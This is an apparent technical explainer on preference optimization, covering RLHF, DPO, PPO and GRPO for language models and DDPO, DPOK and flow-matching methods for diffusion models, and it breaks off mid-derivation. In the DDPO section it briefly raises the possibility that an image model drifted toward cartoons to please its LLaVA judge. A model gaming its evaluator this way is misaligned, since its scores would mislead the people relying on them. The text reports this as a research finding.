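# Preference Optimization Beyond Autoregressive Language Models

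## What does preference training of language models assume?

Preference optimization adjusts a trained generative model so that people prefer its outputs. The training data are comparisons in which a person sees two outputs for the same input and marks the better one. The two dominant methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores outputs, and then trains the generator to produce outputs that score highly. DPO trains the generator directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

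Preference learning began in simulated control, but both methods took their present form on language models, and most of the research still concerns them. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a count from January 2026, 93.5% of alignment studies were on language models and 6.5% were on diffusion models, the family behind most image generators. Part of that gap exists because there is more research on language models overall, which accounted for 89.4% of all the papers counted on the two families. The standard formulas assume properties that text generators have and that image, sound and robot models often lack.

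Two terms from reinforcement learning recur throughout. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, and training limits how far the policy moves from it.

### The probability of a text

An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The sampler draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text $y$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

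$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with parameters $\theta$. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41 (using natural logarithms, here and below). This calculation is exact. When the text already exists, the network can evaluate all the terms in a single pass, because every earlier token is available to condition on.

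### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three stages. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by training it to imitate good answers. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers update the language model based on the scores. The amount of data can be modest. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

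A preference pair holds a prompt $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Turning such pairs into scores takes a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

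Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities, which matters a good deal for DPO. The model is a simplification, since no set of scores fits people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert claims only that it is a useful approximation that often works well.

To build the reward model, developers commonly take the instruction-tuned language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. They then minimize $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which pushes winners' scores above losers'. The last stage maximizes the learned reward minus a penalty:

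$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL penalty is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

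### How DPO removes the reward model

The objective above has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define a new distribution, which takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward high reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging the penalized objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

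The trouble is $Z(x)$, the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, that means roughly $10^{470}$ terms. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

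Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two rewards. The winner and the loser answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains log-probabilities and nothing else. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of an output, which measures how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does:

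$$h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset.

In an example pair with $\beta=0.1$, the winner's log-ratio is +2, so the policy makes it about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model does. The loser's is −3, so the policy makes it about one-twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.97. At the start of training, when policy and reference are identical, every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69.

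The gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of $\sigma$(−margin), which is 0.38 for the pair above and 0.62 for the swapped one. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly thus get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. Log-ratios of −1 for the winner and −6 for the loser also give a margin of 0.5 and the same loss, so the loss can fall during training even if the winner becomes less likely than it was at the start.

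Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO beat human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for their RLHF baseline, and human raters preferred the DPO summaries in 58% of direct comparisons. The lead is respectable, but the models were small and the tasks narrow, so it doesn't settle which method is better in general. Lambert, writing later, thinks reinforcement learning still does better in practice, though he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify. Rafailov and colleagues left generative models in other modalities to future work.

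### Policy gradients, clipping and groups

RLHF proper needs reinforcement learning because choosing a token is a discrete event, and no gradient can flow from the reward back through it. Policy-gradient methods go around the obstacle. They sample outputs, score them, and estimate the direction of improvement as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

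where $J$ is the expected reward and $A$, the advantage, measures how much better an output did than expected. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely, and outputs with a negative one less likely. The reward model can be a black box here, since the calculation needs only its scores. Subtracting an expected score, or baseline, leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes it much less noisy.

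Sampling is expensive, so it is tempting to take several update steps on one batch. But after the first step the outputs come from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A probability ratio, $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, corrects for the mismatch, and if nothing limits that ratio the updates can wreck the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to clip it. With their preferred setting, proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximizes

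$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

Suppose a token has a positive advantage and is now 1.3 times as likely as when the old policy sampled it. The objective is flat above a ratio of 1.2, so this token contributes no gradient. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio drops below 0.8. If the policy has moved in the wrong direction, such as a ratio of 1.3 on a token with a negative advantage, the clip does not apply and the token still contributes its full gradient. Language-model implementations compute the ratio for each token by exponentiating the difference between its log-probabilities under the new and old policies.

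Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result 1. The policies scored 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best KL penalty variant, and −0.39 with neither. These tasks are very different from language, and clipping may not beat a KL penalty everywhere, but training clearly failed here without either.

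PPO usually estimates the baseline with a value network, which for language models tends to be about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with it. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and lets the group serve as its own baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers to a maths question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The rest of the method resembles PPO, including the clipping, except that the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward.

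Because of the division by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same four advantages, although a gap of 0.01 from a learned reward model may well be noise. Lambert discusses a proposal to drop the division, though this would weaken the signal from hard prompts where only a few samples succeed. If all four rewards are equal, the group contains no information. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains language models on mathematics with a variant of GRPO, filters out groups that are all correct or all wrong. It also omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects now do the same. So even language models can be trained without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, at least where a program can check the answer.

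### Diffusion, flow matching and codec tokens

A diffusion model produces its output by removing noise. To generate an image from a prompt $c$, it starts with pure noise $x_T$ and moves through intermediate states $x_t$ to the finished image $x_0$. A fixed forward process $q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})$ adds a little noise at a time, and the model learns the reverse, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. Each move from a noisier state to a cleaner one is called a denoising step. In the standard random sampler, the network predicts the mean of a Gaussian and the sampler draws the next state from it, so the probability density of each individual step is easy to compute.

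The finished image does not. Many different paths of intermediate states could have led to it, and its probability is an integral over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{1:T}$$

This integral cannot be computed in practice, so researchers use a surrogate for the likelihood. One surrogate is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the true log-likelihood. Another is the denoising error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$, the squared difference between the known noise $\epsilon$ added to a finished image and the network's prediction of that noise. The diffusion form of DPO uses such surrogates. Diffusion language models apply the idea to text, with masked tokens instead of noise, and fill in the masked tokens over many steps without a fixed left-to-right order.

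A flow-matching model learns a velocity field $v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, which gives the direction and speed of the sample's movement at every point. In a common version, $t$ runs from 0 for data to 1 for noise, the training path is the straight line $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the velocity to learn is $\epsilon-x_0$. To generate, the sampler starts from noise and follows the field back to $t=0$. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that sampling then means solving a differential equation, and that diffusion models can be sampled the same way. The starting noise is the only source of randomness, because the path that follows is deterministic.

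Audio can be made to fit the language-model setup. A neural audio codec compresses a recording into codec tokens, which are discrete codes for short stretches of audio, and a decoder turns them back into a waveform. At 50 frames a second and four codes per frame, ten seconds of music become 2,000 tokens. An autoregressive model can predict these tokens as it would predict words and compute the exact probability of the sequence. But listeners judge the waveform, and a single token means little to them.

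### Six assumptions

The formulas for language models depend on the following conditions, some of which matter more to DPO and some more to policy gradients.

1. The likelihood is exact and cheap. DPO's log-ratios, PPO's probability ratios and the KL penalty all need the log-probability of an output under two versions of a model. An autoregressive model delivers it in one pass. A diffusion model offers surrogates, and an error in a surrogate need not cancel between winner and loser the way $Z(x)$ does.

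2. Sampling is random by design. A language model draws each token from a distribution, so one prompt yields many different answers, and each draw has a probability that training can raise or lower. If the sampler always took the likeliest token, every answer in a GRPO group would be the same and every advantage would vanish. A flow model still varies with its starting noise, but its individual steps leave nothing to chance, so there is no step probability for the policy gradient to act on.

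3. The steps of generation are meaningful units. Tokens are pieces of words, and a group of them can form a line of argument that someone can mark right or wrong. *DeepSeekMath* used this in a variant that rewards each reasoning step separately. Even the cruder practice of giving all tokens the same advantage works tolerably for text. A denoising step alters the whole image slightly, and it is much less obvious what it would mean for step 14 of 50 to be a mistake.

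4. Fresh samples are cheap. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions; one pass over the pool at that rate would take some 9.2 million answers. DPO can avoid the expense by training on stored pairs, but stored data has its own cost. When *DeepSeekMath* compared two forms of fine-tuning on correct answers, the form that sampled from the current model pulled clearly ahead of the one that sampled from the initial model late in training. Lambert remarks that many completions per prompt come naturally with text and less so with a robot, which would have to return to the same starting state each time.

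5. A judge can assess the output reliably. This one is shaky for text already. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, raters agreed with one another 87% of the time when one summary was much worse, and only 65% when they compared DPO with the best RLHF setting, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, with a prompt that asked it to value concision, agreed with the raters about equally often. With a plainer prompt it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Mathematics escapes the problem because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Few listeners' or viewers' preferences have an answer key.

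6. The output does not pass through an unpredictable environment before someone judges it. In ordinary reinforcement learning an action changes the state of the world, partly by chance, and the next action starts from there. In the language case, as Lambert sets it out, prompts come from a dataset, the completion does not determine the next prompt, and one prompt with one completion makes a whole episode. Language agents that use outside tools already strain this picture, and robots break it, since identical motor commands can lift a cup on one attempt and drop it on the next. Policy gradients cope in principle: the probabilities of the world's responses do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. DPO's closed-form optimum is harder to rescue. It reweights complete outcomes by their reward, and a robot policy can make a firm grip more likely but cannot change the odds that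 a firmly gripped cup slips.

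## How can denoising be trained as a sequence of decisions?

A policy gradient needs the log-probability of whatever the model sampled, and a diffusion model cannot compute it for a finished image. In 2023, two groups independently found that the probabilities of the individual denoising steps could be used instead. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner et al., 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins et al., 2023) combined much the same idea with a KL penalty. Both methods now serve mainly as baselines and starting points for newer methods, many of which keep the decision process described here and change the rest.

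### Why the steps are easier than the image

Each step of the standard random sampler is a draw from a Gaussian. The network predicts the mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampling schedule fixes the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ in advance. The log-density of the draw is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

where the constant does not depend on $\theta$. One prediction from the network gives the mean, and the rest is arithmetic. The density of a whole path from noise to image is a product of such terms:

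$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)=p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

The density of the image alone is the integral of this product over every path that ends at that image. The integral has no closed form because each mean is a complicated nonlinear function of the state before it. Approximating it by brute force, as a sum over discretized paths, is also infeasible. Stable Diffusion, the open text-to-image model that both groups trained, works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. With only ten possible values per number and 50 steps, the sum would have about $10^{819{,}200}$ terms.

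Training can do without it. The reward depends only on the finished image, so its average over images equals its average over paths, and the density of a path is known. Differentiating that average, with the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]=\int r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{0:T}=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

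The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on $\theta$. The right-hand side does not include the probability of the finished image. Averaged over many samples, the estimate equals the true gradient of the expected reward, so it is not a surrogate like an ELBO.

### The decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a sequence of decisions as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a new state and possibly a reward. Black and colleagues mapped denoising onto this process as follows, with the language-model version for comparison.

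| | Language model | Diffusion model in DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and tokens so far | Prompt $c$, step number $t$, noisy image $x_t$ |
| Action | Next token | Next, cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | Distribution over the vocabulary | Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ |
| Transition | Append the token | Replace $x_t$ with $x_{t-1}$ |
| Reward | Score of the full text, at the end | $r(x_0,c)$ at the end, zero before |

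An episode begins with a prompt from the training list and an image of pure noise, and it ends after $T$ steps. The transition is deterministic because the action becomes the next state. All the randomness comes from the starting noise and the policy's draws, not from an unpredictable environment like the ones that complicate robotics. Training multiplies every step's gradient by the same final score, regardless of how much that step affected the result.

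Earlier in 2023, Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee had already applied a policy gradient to a diffusion model, aiming to match the training data in fewer steps. Their reward came from a network trained to tell generated images from real ones, whereas DDPO accepts any reward, including an image's file size. The main alternative to a policy gradient is to differentiate the reward and send the gradient back through the whole denoising chain. Fan and colleagues rejected this method for large models because it takes a lot of memory and can become numerically unstable.

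### From reward to update

The simpler of the two DDPO variants uses the gradient above as it stands, which statisticians call the score-function estimator:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

An advantage $A$ replaces the raw reward. Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt, then computed $A$ by subtracting the mean from the reward and dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO's later group baseline serves a similar purpose.

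One step in one dimension shows what the formula does. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.6. The gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{x_{t-1}-\mu}{\sigma^2}=\frac{0.6-0.5}{0.01}=10$$

The update moves the mean toward the value the sampler drew if the finished image scores better than usual for its prompt, and away from that value if the image scores worse. Backpropagation then adjusts the network's weights to make this shift. This makes the network more likely to repeat random choices that preceded good images, without identifying what was good about them. Over thousands of images, the updates from choices that made no difference average out.

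This estimator allows one update per batch. The second variant reuses a batch as PPO does, with a probability ratio for each denoising step, a correction known as importance sampling:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

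Suppose the first update moves the mean in the example from 0.5 to 0.52. The squared distance to the sample falls from 0.01 to 0.0064, and the ratio becomes

$$\rho_t=\exp\Big(\frac{0.01-0.0064}{2\times0.01}\Big)=e^{0.18}\approx1.20$$

The step is now 20% more likely than when the old model took it. The ratio corrects only for this one step, not for changes in the probabilities of reaching $x_t$ and of the steps that follow $x_{t-1}$. The approximation is therefore good only while the two models stay close, which DDPO enforces with the clipped objective from PPO.

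With PPO's preferred range of 0.8 to 1.2, the step in the example would be right at the limit. Black and colleagues needed a far narrower range, 0.9999 to 1.0001. In the example, shifting the mean from 0.5 to 0.50001 would reach the limit of this range. They report this as a practical finding, without a derivation, but it illustrates how little of a language-model recipe can be copied without retuning. Each training round collected 256 images. The score-function variant made one update from them, and the importance-sampling variant made four, on 64 images each.

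### Reward-weighted regression

There is an easier way to bring a reward into diffusion training, and DDPO's authors used it as their main point of comparison. Reward-weighted regression generates images, scores them, and continues ordinary denoising training on them with a weight for each image:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[w(x_0,c)\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\big],\qquad w(x_0,c)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\kappa\,r(x_0,c)}$$

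Here $\kappa$ controls how strongly the weight depends on the reward. Black and colleagues set it to 0.2. At that setting, if two images for the same prompt have rewards that differ by 2, the better one gets about 1.5 times the weight. They also tried a cruder version that trained only on the best tenth of the images.

This method treats generation as a one-step decision process in which the prompt is the state and the entire image is the action. The policy is then $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, which is intractable to evaluate. For a model with an exact log-likelihood, the exponential weighting approximately maximizes reward under a KL constraint. That justification fails for a diffusion model because the denoising error comes from a variational bound on the log-likelihood.

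A second weakness is that all the weights in the formula are positive, so training imitates a bad image less than a good one but never moves the model away from it. A policy gradient does move the model away from an image with a negative advantage. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, that weighted fine-tuning struggles to find solutions outside the distribution of its training data.

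DDPO earned higher rewards than both versions of reward-weighted regression on all three tasks in the main comparison. Regression also trained on older data, because it collected 10,000 images per round while DDPO collected 256. Black and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap by making the regression rounds smaller and more frequent. Doing so improved regression up to a point and then made it worse, and no setting matched DDPO's final scores. They attribute DDPO's advantage to its multi-step formulation, but regression also lacks DDPO's push away from bad images. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, and later work suggests that the push matters a great deal.

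### What DDPO did to Stable Diffusion

The experiments started from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and trained only the denoising network, leaving the text encoder and image compressor unchanged. Two of the rewards were deliberately simple. One was higher for smaller JPEG files, and the other was higher for larger ones. Captions on the web rarely mention file size, so it can't be controlled through the prompt, and any improvement must come from the reward. The prompts for both tasks were the names of the 398 animal categories in ImageNet, a standard image dataset. The model learned to shrink the files by removing backgrounds and smoothing what remained, and to enlarge them by adding fine noise and sharp edges.

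A third reward came from the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images, which makes this task a form of RLHF. With 45 common animals as prompts, the diffusion model shifted from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. This shift makes sense because most of the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data contain artwork. The importance-sampling variant did slightly better than the score-function variant, probably because it made more updates.

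Black and colleagues also compared DDPO with universal guidance, which leaves the model unchanged and uses the predictor's gradient to steer each image during sampling. On the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with guidance and 6.63 after DDPO training with 20,000 reward evaluations. Guidance took almost two minutes per image on one graphics processor, while the trained model took four seconds. The comparison covers only one prompt and 50 images per method, so the evidence is stronger for the difference in speed than for the difference in quality.

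The most ambitious reward measured how well an image matched its prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each generated image, and BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, compared the description with the prompt. The prompts combined the 45 animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. Training made the images visibly more faithful to their prompts without any human labels. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have provided almost no signal. The model's images for that prompt improved during training because it was also learning from easier prompts.

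Nearly all of these images also became more cartoon-like, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. The researchers suggest that this happened either because pictures of animals doing household chores are mostly illustrations in the original training data or because simple cartoons are easier for LLaVA to describe, but they did not test which is right. The second explanation would be more worrying, since the image model would then be adapting to LLaVA, its judge. They also note that training for too long ruins the images, and they picked the last good checkpoints by hand.

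The improvements extended beyond the training prompts. Aesthetic scores rose for 38 animals that the model had not seen during fine-tuning and, to a lesser degree, for 50 ordinary objects such as toasters and chairs. For prompt matching, the evidence is a selection of successful images of new activities such as "taking an exam", with no measured success rate. The study covers mostly animals and household objects.

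### The KL penalty in DPOK

DPOK uses the same states, actions and final reward, and adds the KL penalty familiar from RLHF. Ideally the penalty would compare the policy's distribution of finished images with the reference model's, but both are intractable. Fan and colleagues penalize an upper bound, which adds up the differences at each step along the policy's own paths:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

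The bound holds because a path includes its final image, so two models are at least as easy to tell apart by their paths as by their final images alone. Each term on the right compares two Gaussians of equal width and equals $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$. In the earlier example, a mean of 0.52 against a reference of 0.5 gives 0.0004/0.02, or 0.02. Fifty such steps would add up to 1. The bound can overestimate the divergence between the image distributions, since the sum is positive even when two models reach the same distribution by different paths. DPOK also omits one term of the exact gradient to save computation.

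In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and ImageReward, a reward model trained on a large set of human assessments of images and their prompts. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of four prompts: a green rabbit, a cat and a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. For comparison, they trained other models by supervised learning on the same number of images (20,000), all generated by the original model and weighted by reward. Eight human raters judged 40 images per prompt from each method and, on average, preferred the reinforcement-learning images for both prompt match and image quality. The supervised models often produced over-saturated colours.

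Larger runs trained one model on many prompts at once. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 captions from MS-COCO, a photo dataset, and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from the DrawBench test set. A separate aesthetic score rose by only 0.04 in both cases, but this showed that training had not reduced aesthetic quality by that measure. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a brand of that name appears in its web data. Fine-tuning on that prompt led the model to draw flowers instead and raised the ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12.

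It is less clear whether the KL penalty was necessary. In a test on the green rabbit prompt alone, training without it produced worse images, with unnatural shapes and colours. But when Black and colleagues trained a single model on all four DPOK prompts with no penalty, it scored higher than DPOK's four separate models on both ImageReward and the aesthetic measure after 20,000 reward evaluations. The two teams used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but it does show that a narrow clip and an early stop could work well without the penalty on small sets of prompts.

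Both teams relied on ready-made reward functions. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) later used the DDPO update with live human judgments in *HERO*. A person marks each image in a batch as good or bad and picks the best one. A small network learns from these choices to place good images near the best, and each image's reward is its similarity to the best. About 500 judgments were enough for tasks such as drawing exactly one blue rose in a vase. This tunes the model to one person's wishes for a particular task, a much narrower goal than fitting the public's taste.

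### What it costs

To evaluate a stored denoising path, the network must process every noisy image along it, whereas a stored text can be evaluated in a single pass. DDPO used 50 steps per image with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that computes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then mixes them to strengthen the prompt's influence. Each image therefore required 100 predictions, and generating the 50,000 images of a typical run required five million, before any training on them. Black and colleagues report that this took about four hours on a pod of Google's TPU chips.

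Dropping guidance during training did not work either. In tests with reward-weighted regression, training only the prediction with the prompt made models deteriorate after the first round, apparently because the mixing weight no longer suited the changed network. Training the mixed prediction, which the sampler also uses, solved the problem.

Memory is also a constraint, because the program has to keep the intermediate images of every path and compute a gradient at every step. Since the gradient is a sum over steps, the program can process them one at a time and accumulate the results, which needs far less memory than differentiating through the whole chain. The saving depends on the implementation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the score-function variant as a baseline, calculating the probabilities while sampling, and reports that memory limited this baseline to gradients through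 at most two steps.

The most serious restriction is the need for noise. The gradient in the one-dimensional example was the distance from the mean divided by $\sigma^2$. For a draw one standard deviation from the mean, it equals $1/\sigma$, so it grows from 10 to 100 if $\sigma$ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. Flow models normally have $\sigma=0$, where there is no density to differentiate. The Gaussian form is also a good approximation only for small steps, which *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) cites as a reason training along the path is slow.

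Users mostly prefer deterministic samplers, which are faster and more consistent. In theory, a pretrained diffusion model produces the same distribution of images with a deterministic sampler as with a random one, but reward training breaks this equivalence because it only controls the final images from the random sampler. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference after DDPO training on ImageReward in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. The original model scored 0.32. At the usual noise level, the trained model scored 0.92 with the random sampler and 0.84 with the deterministic one, so the deterministic sampler kept most of the gain. Raising the noise during training by a factor of 1.2 increased the deterministic score to 0.92, but a factor of 1.5 lowered it to 0.77.

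### What replaced DDPO and DPOK

Some successors to DDPO still treat the denoising path as a sequence of decisions but change the training algorithm. *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026) describes Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO as combining DDPO's decision process with GRPO's group baseline. These methods added noise to the sampler and applied the approach to flow-matching models, which now produce many of the best images. Other developers skip reward-driven sampling and train on stored preference pairs with a diffusion form of DPO.

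Another approach trains on finished images instead of the denoising path. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that path-based training requires slow random samplers, complicates guidance, and ignores the forward noising process on which the model was originally trained. Their method generates images with any sampler and converts each reward to a number between 0 and 1. It then adds fresh noise to the images, as in pretraining, and fits the network with a two-part loss that pulls its predictions toward high-reward images and pushes them away from low-reward ones. The method does not compute likelihoods or store intermediate images.

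In form, this is close to reward-weighted regression, but it adds the push away from bad images that reward-weighted regression lacks. When Zheng and colleagues removed that push, rewards collapsed almost at once. With it, their method was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in clock time on four tasks. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right colours and positions, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 somewhat exaggerates the gain, because it comes from a model without guidance, and ordinary guidance alone raises that model's score to 0.63.

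*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) builds on this forward-process approach for its speed, and *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) describes it as popular for the same reason. The latter also warns that training on images from short, coarse sampling runs can make the model's own output coarser. *DiffusionART* (2026) argues that neither approach is both efficient and stable without tuning for each task. It traces some of the instability to a mismatch between the noisy images created by forward noising and those the sampler visits. It therefore keeps the regression loss but applies it to the states and actions of real denoising paths, which restores part of DDPO's decision process.

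## How can reinforcement learning explore when the sampler is deterministic?

A flow-matching model follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so it always takes the same step from a given state, and that step has no probability density for an update to raise or lower. For example, if a step takes a sample from 1.0 to 0.96, even a small update might change the result to 0.959. The updated model then assigns zero probability to the stored value of 0.96, so PPO and GRPO can't use the ratio of new to old step probabilities that they depend on.

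An ODE defines an exact likelihood, which one can compute by tracking how much the velocity field stretches or squeezes space along the path. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) thought this required too much computation, so they made the sampler random instead. Computing the likelihood also would not have helped with exploration, because the starting noise would still have been the only source of variety.

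### Adding noise without changing the distribution

Noise added to every step would normally spoil the images, because it spreads the samples out. Flow-GRPO adds a second term that cancels the spreading. Let $p_t$ be the density of the noisy images at time $t$, where $t=1$ is pure noise and $t=0$ is data. Noise of strength $\sigma_t$ changes this density at the rate

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p_t=\nabla\cdot\Big(p_t\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t\Big)$$

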